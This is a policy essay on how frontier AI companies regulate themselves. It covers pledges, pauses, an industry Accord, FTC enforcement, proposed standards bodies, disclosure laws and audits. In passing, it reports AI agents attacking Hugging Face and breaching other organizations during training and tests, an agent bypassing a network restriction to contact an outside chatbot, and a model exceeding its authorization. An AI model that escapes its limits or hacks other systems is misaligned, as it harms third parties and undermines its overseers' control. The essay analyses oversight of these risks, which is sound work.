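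According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who sat on the panel, complained that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built anything durable to replace it.

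The change has a reasonable defence. As with the two firms, a company that is careful alone does badly against a fast rival, so investors, staff and rivals may never have believed a promise to be careful whatever happened. And if a careful developer drops out, the race continues without it. An honest conditional promise may be better than an unconditional one that the company would break under pressure.

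The new condition removes the promise when a rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. A company with a large lead loses little by pausing and may not need a pledge to make it do so. The company itself also judges whether its lead is significant. Stelling and colleagues had already found frameworks becoming weaker without clear explanation. If a company can rewrite a promise before it becomes difficult to keep, outsiders should give the promise little weight.

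### Pauses in 2026

Yet the companies did pause some of their work more than once in 2026. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations with outside parties and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. It later delayed pretraining by six weeks.

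OpenAI's broadest pause came in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

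A few days later, news came that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. This is the best evidence in the record for self-regulation. The company tested a product, found a serious fault before customers could use it, and gave up the launch, though no law required it to.

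OpenAI gave up fairly little by shelving the model. By 19 November, less than eight weeks later, it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi, *AI #195*). Gray Swan measured a low cheating rate, which suggests that the newer model is better behaved, though a model that rarely cheats on tasks could still exceed its authority. A safety framework is supposed to produce delays like this one, but a two-month delay to repair a model doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the repair took two years.

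Most of these pauses also followed an accident. The companies chose when to stop and when to start again, and the public relied largely on them to learn of the pauses. Sam Altman's September promise to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI could eventually reduce that reliance. By early December, the company had announced that it was allowing "at least some form of" embedded evaluators, as Zvi put it in *AI #197*, so it has kept that promise at least in part.

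### When the agents got out

The strongest evidence against leaving safety to the companies is that their own AI systems attacked other people's computers during testing and training. In judging self-regulation, it matters who noticed the attacks and how long the public waited to learn about them.

| Event | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
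| Anthropic models break into three organizations | Tests dating back to April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer 2026 | OpenAI disclosed it by 25 September |
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September 2026 | OpenAI disclosed it by 25 September |

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that it was probably responsible, according to the dates in OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI didn't notice its agents attacking another company, so it can't yet rely on its own monitoring, however sincere its intentions.

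Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches itself, but more than three months after the earliest of the tests. Anthropic has since reported a fourth case, and Meta has also reported a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some of the organizations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. This counts in the companies' favour, since they could have kept quiet about break-ins that their victims had missed. It also means that nobody can know how many such cases other developers have kept to themselves. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* cites a report that AI companies and security researchers are investigating thousands of incidents.

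It is hard to say which promise these events broke. The 2023 commitments asked companies to test their models for hacking ability, and OpenAI and Anthropic were doing roughly that when the break-ins happened. The frameworks were mostly about making models safe to release. This weakness was visible beforehand. In 2025 Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safeguards against losing control of a model were badly underdeveloped and were often just lists of research ideas. The July index, which used evidence gathered before the attack on Hugging Face, advised OpenAI to assess a model's risks before widespread internal use. Companies chose which dangers their frameworks covered, and nobody had the authority to make them add one they had missed.

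### The Accord

Under the Accord of 29 September, which covers that danger, each company should make sure that its models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. The one-page text describes four layers of control, which the National Law Review compares to the internal checks that banks and public companies already use. On 3 December, officials from the president's AI task force met the signatories and set dates for the layers, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported.

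| Layer | What each company should do | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
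| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that problems get fixed | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

As of early December 2026, none of these dates has passed. They make the Accord easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But none of them is a deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet them all without an outsider having examined any of its controls. The "minimum" standards due in January are internal ones. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on common standards, and an industry standards body may eventually take over that work.

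The Cato Institute, which supports this mix of audits and self-regulation, also approves that the Accord spells out companies' duties and lets them choose their own auditors. This avoids the usual problems of having the government license auditors. Cato also has reservations, mostly about the government's role. A new developer that never signed has no duties, and smaller companies had no say in rules that may one day bind them. The Accord also sets no limit on what the government may do to a company that falls short. Nobody knows whether a good audit protects a developer from legal action, or whether the penalty for a bad one would be a fine or an export ban. Cato thinks this vagueness invites abuse by the executive branch.

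Wheeler (2026) of the Brookings Institution objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight reaches. He had put the principle more bluntly in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework*: "Power does not regulate itself." He makes this criticism even though Brookings receives money from Google, Amazon and Meta. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) still recommended accepting AI executives' summer offer to help set common standards with the G7 governments, provided that governments and civil society took part and the standards could be enforced.

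The most practical criticism comes from a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, enforceable and possible to monitor. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the negotiator points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can prove a statement that uses them false. The word "will" appears only in the promise to hold meetings. The dates of 3 December partly fix this by making three of the layers verifiable, but they don't show that any layer is effective.

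*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump expected the signatories to police each other because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. The summer's events give little support to that theory. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI launched its new flagship model seven weeks later. Rivals would also struggle to police each other without information, and the Accord doesn't require any company to publish its audits or show them to anyone outside. Cato's defence and Wheeler's attack therefore both depend on what the auditors will get to see and whom they may tell, which is still unknown.

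### Can the government enforce a promise?

In response to the lack of penalties, Cato points to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices. A company may have no duty to publish a safety policy, but if it publishes one and doesn't follow it, the FTC can accuse it of misleading the public. The agency has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

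The FTC would have to show that a statement was misleading and that it would affect customers' decisions. It is easier to show that a factual claim such as "We have hired an independent auditor" is false than to disprove "We believe each company should have robust controls", which is nearly impossible. The announcements due by 31 December could therefore be easier for the FTC to act on than the Accord itself, provided that the companies describe their controls in some detail.

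Enforcement is also slow. The FTC usually obtains an order against a company for a first deception, and the company faces large fines only if it breaks that order. In 2012 Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement, a delay that would be very long in AI. Cato raises a version of this problem by asking whether the FTC would wait for a settlement before acting further.

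On 30 September, the day after the signing, an official confirmed that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The investigation may end without an accusation, but it makes the threat of FTC action more believable than it was when the companies signed the 2023 commitments. How hard the agency pushes will depend on its leaders, who serve a president who wants the companies to police themselves.

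A California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is also small for companies that raise billions.

If the state or the FTC punishes broken promises, companies have a reason to promise less, because those that promise most face the most legal risk. They can replace "will" with "may", or drop a promise altogether, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Neither change would be deceptive if the company announced it openly. A government that wants to prevent this has to decide for itself what companies must promise.

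## Industry standards bodies under government supervision

A government can make safety promises binding by supervising an industry's self-regulation instead of writing every rule itself. American stockbrokers have worked under this system since the late 1930s, and most American plans to apply it to AI are modeled on the brokers' regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

### How FINRA works

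FINRA is a private, nonprofit organisation with more than 3,000 member firms. With few exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the public must join, so expulsion puts it out of business. Members fund FINRA, mainly through fees based on their income, staff numbers and trades.

FINRA's staff draft new rules and its board approves them. The board has 12 public governors, who may have no significant business ties to member firms, and 10 governors from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the financial markets, then invites public comment on each rule and decides whether it takes effect. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the SEC can also add to, delete from or cancel the rules of any body it supervises, though it rarely edits them.

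Examiners inspect each firm at least once every four years, and the riskiest firms every year. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm and bar individuals from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time, for misleading customers and for failures that locked them out of their accounts. The fine was about 6% of Robinhood's revenue the year before. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision, so FINRA's harshest penalty now depends heavily on the government.

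FINRA has also failed badly. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member, and examiners visited it for years without discovering his investment fraud, which collapsed in 2008. FINRA said in its defence that it had authority over the brokerage but not over the advisory business in which Madoff ran the fraud. The SEC had authority over that business and missed the fraud too, despite repeated warnings. An AI body's authority could also be too narrow. The worst AI accidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing or training models, and a body that only reviewed products before release might never have examined that work.

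### Two designs from Google

The best-known proposal of this kind for AI came in July 2026 from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a standards body that industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. Hassabis has since stepped down from running Google's AI work and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

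Under Hassabis's plan, the body chooses benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model. Its developer voluntarily shares the model for review up to 30 days before release. The body, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories, tests whether the model can help with hacking or biological weapons, shows signs of deception, or tries to get around its own safeguards. At first the body consults developers about the tests. Later it writes its own and keeps them secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Once the process has been shown to work, a model must pass the tests before it can be sold in the United States. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

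The first stage would change less than it seems to, because the White House already lets companies submit models up to 30 days before release, under unpublished rules, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. A body with published rules would still be an improvement. TechCentral compares the plan with the government's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, which forced the company to disable the model worldwide for two weeks. Under Hassabis's plan, testers would have examined Fable 5 beforehand, and Anthropic would have worked with them on flaws found later. But the government would keep the export-control powers it used in June, so a determined administration could do the same again.

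The move from voluntary to compulsory review is the weakest part of the design. Hassabis says it "could quickly follow", but he gives no date and does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. In Fortune (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said he understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a clear and precise roadmap out of that stage. Wheeler of Brookings similarly warns in TechCentral that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis expects the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab" to draw companies in. That may well persuade a company to submit a model, but it gives the company no reason to hold back one that fails.

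A few weeks earlier, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had proposed a different design, a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO) under an agency such as the Commerce Department. In the near term, the FARO would mostly check procedures. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and an outside auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed it and report confidentially to the FARO. Before releasing a substantially new frontier model, the developer would attest that it had followed its framework and tested the model properly. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, call this self-certification and contrast it with a government power to block a release.

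So in its early years the FARO would enforce the companies' own promises, however vague. Google wants common technical standards to replace these later, with auditors checking the models' safety as well as the paperwork. It is also unclear how much of the scheme would be compulsory. The white paper compares the FARO to bodies whose rules bind their members, but Google's announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits "voluntary".

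### From a federal plan to a private one

For a while the government seemed likely to take up the idea. *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would answer to the SEC. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had welcomed Hassabis's proposal. Amodei also wanted outside testing, but he preferred a federal agency with legal power to block releases.

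Officials circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation, but the plan stalled without enough support inside the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly advised Trump against the idea in a phone call.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI kept talking among themselves, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays what unnamed people told The Information about it later that month. They said the body would open by early 2027 without government oversight, set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents,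 and certify outside auditors. Stan's outlet could not verify the report, and the companies had not launched the body by early December. The companies that signed the Accord are supposed to hire auditors by 31 December, so they may choose them before there is a body to certify them.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's framework | Google's FARO | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly the industry | The industry | Not announced |
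| Who sits on the board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Independent experts and open-source representatives, among others | Independent directors and industry representatives | Not announced |
| Who appoints the board | Members elect the industry governors; the board picks the public ones | Not specified | Not specified | Not announced |
| What it can do to a company | Fine, suspend or expel it | At first nothing; later, keep a failed model off the US market | Enforce standards, by means not specified | Not announced |
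| Who is exempt | Firms that don't trade securities for the public | Developers of less capable models | At first, developers whose models took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train | Presumably any company that doesn't join |
| Government agency above it | SEC | Not named | Commerce, Treasury or Energy suggested | None |
| Stage in early December 2026 | In operation | Proposal | Proposal | Reported plan |

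Neither Google design specifies who would choose the board, which would decide how strict the rules were. Thomas, who had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, has a good answer. Under his plan, members would elect the industry governors, so no company would own a seat, and there would be two or three more independent governors than industry ones. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups of governors, and the government could veto the choice. The government would also decide which developers must join, because existing members could otherwise set the threshold to suit themselves.

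An AI standards body would be harder to fund than a financial one. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can anger any one of them without endangering its budget, but an AI body might get a fifth of its money from the company it was investigating. Thomas suggests a levy on sellers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. This would spread the burden well beyond the frontier developers, but it would not make the body fully independent of them, since Google is both a frontier developer and a large seller of computing power.

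### Chemicals and nuclear power

Other industries have tried to police themselves after a disaster, and two of them make a useful comparison.

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Four years later the main association of American chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Companies agreed to more than 100 practices covering pollution, plant safety, transport and dealings with neighbours. But companies reported on their own progress, no outsider had to check the reports, and the association is not known to have expelled a member for falling short in the programme's first decade.

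*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using the US government's inventory of toxic emissions to follow more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996. It compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with the level expected for its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

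The likely reason is that membership made a company look responsible whether or not it did the work membership required. A company with a bad record gained the most from membership and had little reason to fear losing it. In the 2000s the association began requiring outside certification, roughly what critics had asked for.

Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about 69%. Companies choose whether to join, which makes both of the economists' estimates less certain. But the difference makes sense, because an explosion is expensive for the company that has it and embarrassing for every other chemical company, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from steady pollution.

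The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 scared the nuclear industry. By the end of that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Joseph Rees tells its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other plants spends about two weeks inspecting each plant. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but the industry's chief executives see each other's at a private meeting. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

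The industry's record improved a great deal. In 1980 the average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 1990s it had fewer than two. American plants produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, tightened its own rules during the same period. Every plant also belonged to INPO, so there was no outside group for comparison, as there was for Responsible Care. Most people who have studied INPO still judge it a success, and Rees gives a convincing account of how embarrassment in front of their peers led executives to act when a government inspector might not have persuaded them.

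Embarrassment alone was not always enough, though. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In March 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, which was much harder to ignore now that the government had closed the plant. The company's two top executives soon left.

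The companies put up with all this because, as Rees's title indicates, a careless operator was a direct threat to the careful ones. After Three Mile Island, the companies believed that a second serious accident at any plant could close the whole industry. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute to compensation if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance.

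### Would an AI body have what INPO had?

An AI standards body, like INPO, would have few members, and they would fear each other's accidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, senators questioned OpenAI, but the Federal Trade Commission's investigation also covered Anthropic and other developers. A much worse accident could lead to a harsh law for all of them. In this respect, AI looks more like nuclear power than like the chemical industry, whose pollution is routine.

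The nuclear companies of the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies, so they could lend each other engineers and share their failures without losing customers. Frontier AI developers, however, compete for the same customers, and a rival's accident may send business their way. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports Musk's proposal that competing laboratories test each other's models before release. INPO's experience suggests that this could work well technically, since the people who best understand a plant are those who run another one. But an Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inside an OpenAI model would learn things of great commercial value to Anthropic. A body with its own permanent staff avoids that problem, and Thomas estimates that such staff would cost about $1 million a year each.

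Most of the AI plans lack sanctions. The Cato Institute (2026) suggests that an AI self-regulatory organisation could order a company to repair weak safeguards or recommend that a model lose its certification. Losing certification would matter if the law, or enough large customers, required models to be certified. The standards body Hassabis proposes would have a strong sanction in its compulsory stage, when a model that failed could not be sold in the United States. In its voluntary stage, it could at most create bad publicity by publishing the results.

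A private body without government supervision would also face legal risk if it punished anyone. The article *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats competition law as the main limit on private regulation. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against the exchange for making its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker without telling him why or giving him a hearing. A smaller AI company could make a similar complaint if three leading competitors denied it a certificate. Fair procedures would reduce the risk, but supervision by a public agency would reduce it much more, especially if Congress exempted the body from competition law.

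Membership is another problem for the planned Standards Authority. Its three founders probably need it least, since they scored best in both the study of the White House commitments and the Future of Life Institute's July index. Responsible Care, by contrast, attracted heavy polluters who wanted its label. Meta has not embraced the planned Authority, and a developer that stayed out could release models without following its rules. FINRA and INPO avoided this problem because every firm had to join FINRA and every nuclear operator joined INPO.

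Government backing is therefore important. Thomas would let the supervising agency request a rule on a subject by a deadline and write its own if the industry's version were inadequate, which would give companies a reason to write a serious rule quickly. He would also require models to pass safety tests before a developer used them internally, which Hassabis and Google do not propose. Such tests might have caught some of the behaviour behind the summer's break-ins, but not all of it, because OpenAI was already running a test when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

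Backing from this government is also risky. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor would follow the party in power. To keep the rules stable, he relies on a board that the president cannot remove. That would help, but a president who controlled the supervisor could still influence which rules took effect.

Congress could instead give an ordinary agency the industry funding, high salaries and quick procedures that make these bodies attractive. Thomas concedes this but observes that Congress has never done so, while it has created several supervised industry bodies. Alternatively, Hadfield and Clark (2023) suggest in *Regulatory Markets* that the government require companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. If there were several such regulators, the industry would find it harder to capture them all.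 But companies would look for the most lenient one, so the government would have to check that each regulator made its clients safer.

Creating an AI standards body with binding powers would require a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the companies had not even agreed among themselves on what the standards should be. Until Congress acts, Thomas proposes that the president use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would protect participating companies from antitrust liability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing institute, would approve their standards, and federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that met them. This purchasing rule would influence a developer like Meta only as far as it wanted to sell to the government.

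## Disclosure laws and independent audits

A government that can't define a safe model can still require developers to explain what they are doing about safety, and punish them for lying. A disclosure law does only this, so the company still decides what to build and release. Such laws attract unusually broad support. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, sees both large developers and safety advocates backing disclosure and outside audits.

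### How a disclosure duty works

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any company that has used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a company must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it protects the model's weights from theft. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. If the company changes its framework significantly, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. It must also publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments.

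The company must report a serious accident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also sends the office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

A company's safety engineers can tell whether staff follow its framework, which an official cannot learn by reading it. The law therefore forbids companies from punishing employees who work on these risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company.

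The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include failing to publish or report, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and not following the company's own framework. A false statement made reasonably and in good faith isn't a violation.

Companies could avoid fines by writing vague frameworks, and New York's legislators tried to make this harder. California's law requires developers to describe their "approach" to each subject, while New York's RAISE Act requires them to describe in detail how they handle it.

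A company that drafts its own safety rules has a big advantage in a dispute over what they mean, whether or not its reading is right. In February 2026, in an early dispute over California's SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

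### The laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue | All providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
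| Main documents | Public safety framework and a report on each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework, plus a disclosure statement filed with a new state office | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data; for systemic-risk models, a framework and risk report sent to the EU's AI Office under the Code |
| Deadline for reporting accidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
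| Protection for staff | Own rules and an anonymous channel | None of its own; general state law applies | EU whistleblower rules, from 2 August 2026 |
| Outside checks | Framework must explain how the company uses outside assessors | Framework must explain how the company uses outside assessors | The Code requires outside evaluators for systemic-risk models, with exceptions |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025 and fines from 2 August 2026; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
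| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois has a similar statute, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a guide to a federal bill, lists it with the California and New York laws as "closely related".

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

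The EU's fines can be much larger than the American ones. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe $600 million in Europe, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Most of the pressure on companies in California therefore has to come from bad publicity or court orders.

Regulators have had little time to use these powers. New York's law isn't in force yet, and the EU couldn't fine a model provider until August.

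Under California's and New York's disclosure laws, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Both laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but they exclude evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's hacking test was such an evaluation. The laws may therefore not have required a report of the year's best-known case, even though they were written for this kind of accident.

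The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the federal bill that Trahan's guide summarises, covers four kinds of critical incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of them require no harm: stolen or altered weights, loss of control, and deception of the developer. A developer would have 72 hours to report after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened. Such a deadline doesn't help much when the developer doesn't know what its models are doing. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due on the 23rd, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly.

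### What an audit involves

Readers of a safety framework can't check it, and publishing more would not entirely solve the problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and that interpreting them takes expertise. They want outside auditors to see the confidential material and publish conclusions that everyone else can rely on, as accountants do for company finances.

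Suppose a developer claims that criminals can't use its model to plan a cyberattack. Under the proposal, an audit of that claim would go roughly as follows.

1. **Scope.** The auditor settles which claims and systems to examine. Testing the public chatbot isn't enough, because a model that only staff use can also do damage, and so can a thief who copies it. The auditor therefore looks at the company as a whole, including its computers and how it makes decisions.
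2. **Access.** The company opens its private records, which may include the model's internal workings, its training process and minutes of safety meetings. It also makes staff available for interviews. A few auditors might read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.
3. **Evidence.** The auditor chooses its own tests instead of just rerunning the company's, and keeps them from becoming something the company can train the model to pass. It also checks whether the safeguards described on paper are switched on.
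4. **Opinion.** A report sets out what the auditor examined, its conclusions and reasoning, how confident readers should be, and what the company should fix. The company can correct factual errors but not bargain over the conclusions. Its board gets the full report and the public may get a shortened one.
5. **Follow-up.** The report lists the assumptions on which it depends, and lapses when they stop being true. A new model or a serious accident triggers another review, and automated checks run in between.

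An AI audit differs most from a financial audit in its last step. A company's accounts for 2025 don't change in 2026, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an update to an AI system can make a finding about it misleading within days.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far a reader can trust an audit. At Level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mostly about the properties of a particular system. At Level 2, auditors must see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at risks across the company. The proposal recommends Level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. At Level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

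The Accord's signatories are supposed to hire auditors by 31 December. Because Levels 3 and 4 aren't technically or organisationally feasible yet, even very good auditors can't guarantee that nobody is deceiving them.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations would gain if the law required audits. But the proposal also says that half of the service can't be delivered, which people trying to oversell a service don't usually admit.

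### Following the rules and being safe

A developer might promise to run ten safety tests, run all ten, and still release a dangerous model because the tests were poor. An auditor who checked only whether the company had kept its promises would find nothing wrong. The same auditor would fault a company that skipped a promised test, even if its model was harmless.

The FRONTIER Act creates two separate audits. The first is a yearly compliance audit, in which an outside auditor examines the company's internal controls, reports whether it has substantially followed its own framework and describes any important departures. The second is a continuing assessment of whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. An independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses, carries out this assessment and reports at least every six months.

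King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports this design because Congress doesn't have to write technical standards into a statute, where they would soon be out of date. That is an advantage, but the verifiers still need a standard, and the bill's is odd. It accepts safeguards if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

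A model might be expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but still have, after every precaution, a 10% chance of causing a $400 billion disaster. The expected loss is $40 billion, less than the benefits, so on a plain reading the safeguards pass. Few people would call that safe, particularly those who would suffer the disaster without sharing in the profits. The test also becomes easier to pass as a model becomes more useful. And since nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster very well, a verifier who guessed 10% and one who guessed 15% would reach opposite verdicts.

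A favourable report would mean that the verifier judged the precautions worthwhile. This is more than a compliance audit offers, but it does not establish that the model is safe. Testing the model directly gives better evidence of what it can do, but testers can report only the dangers they find.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution.

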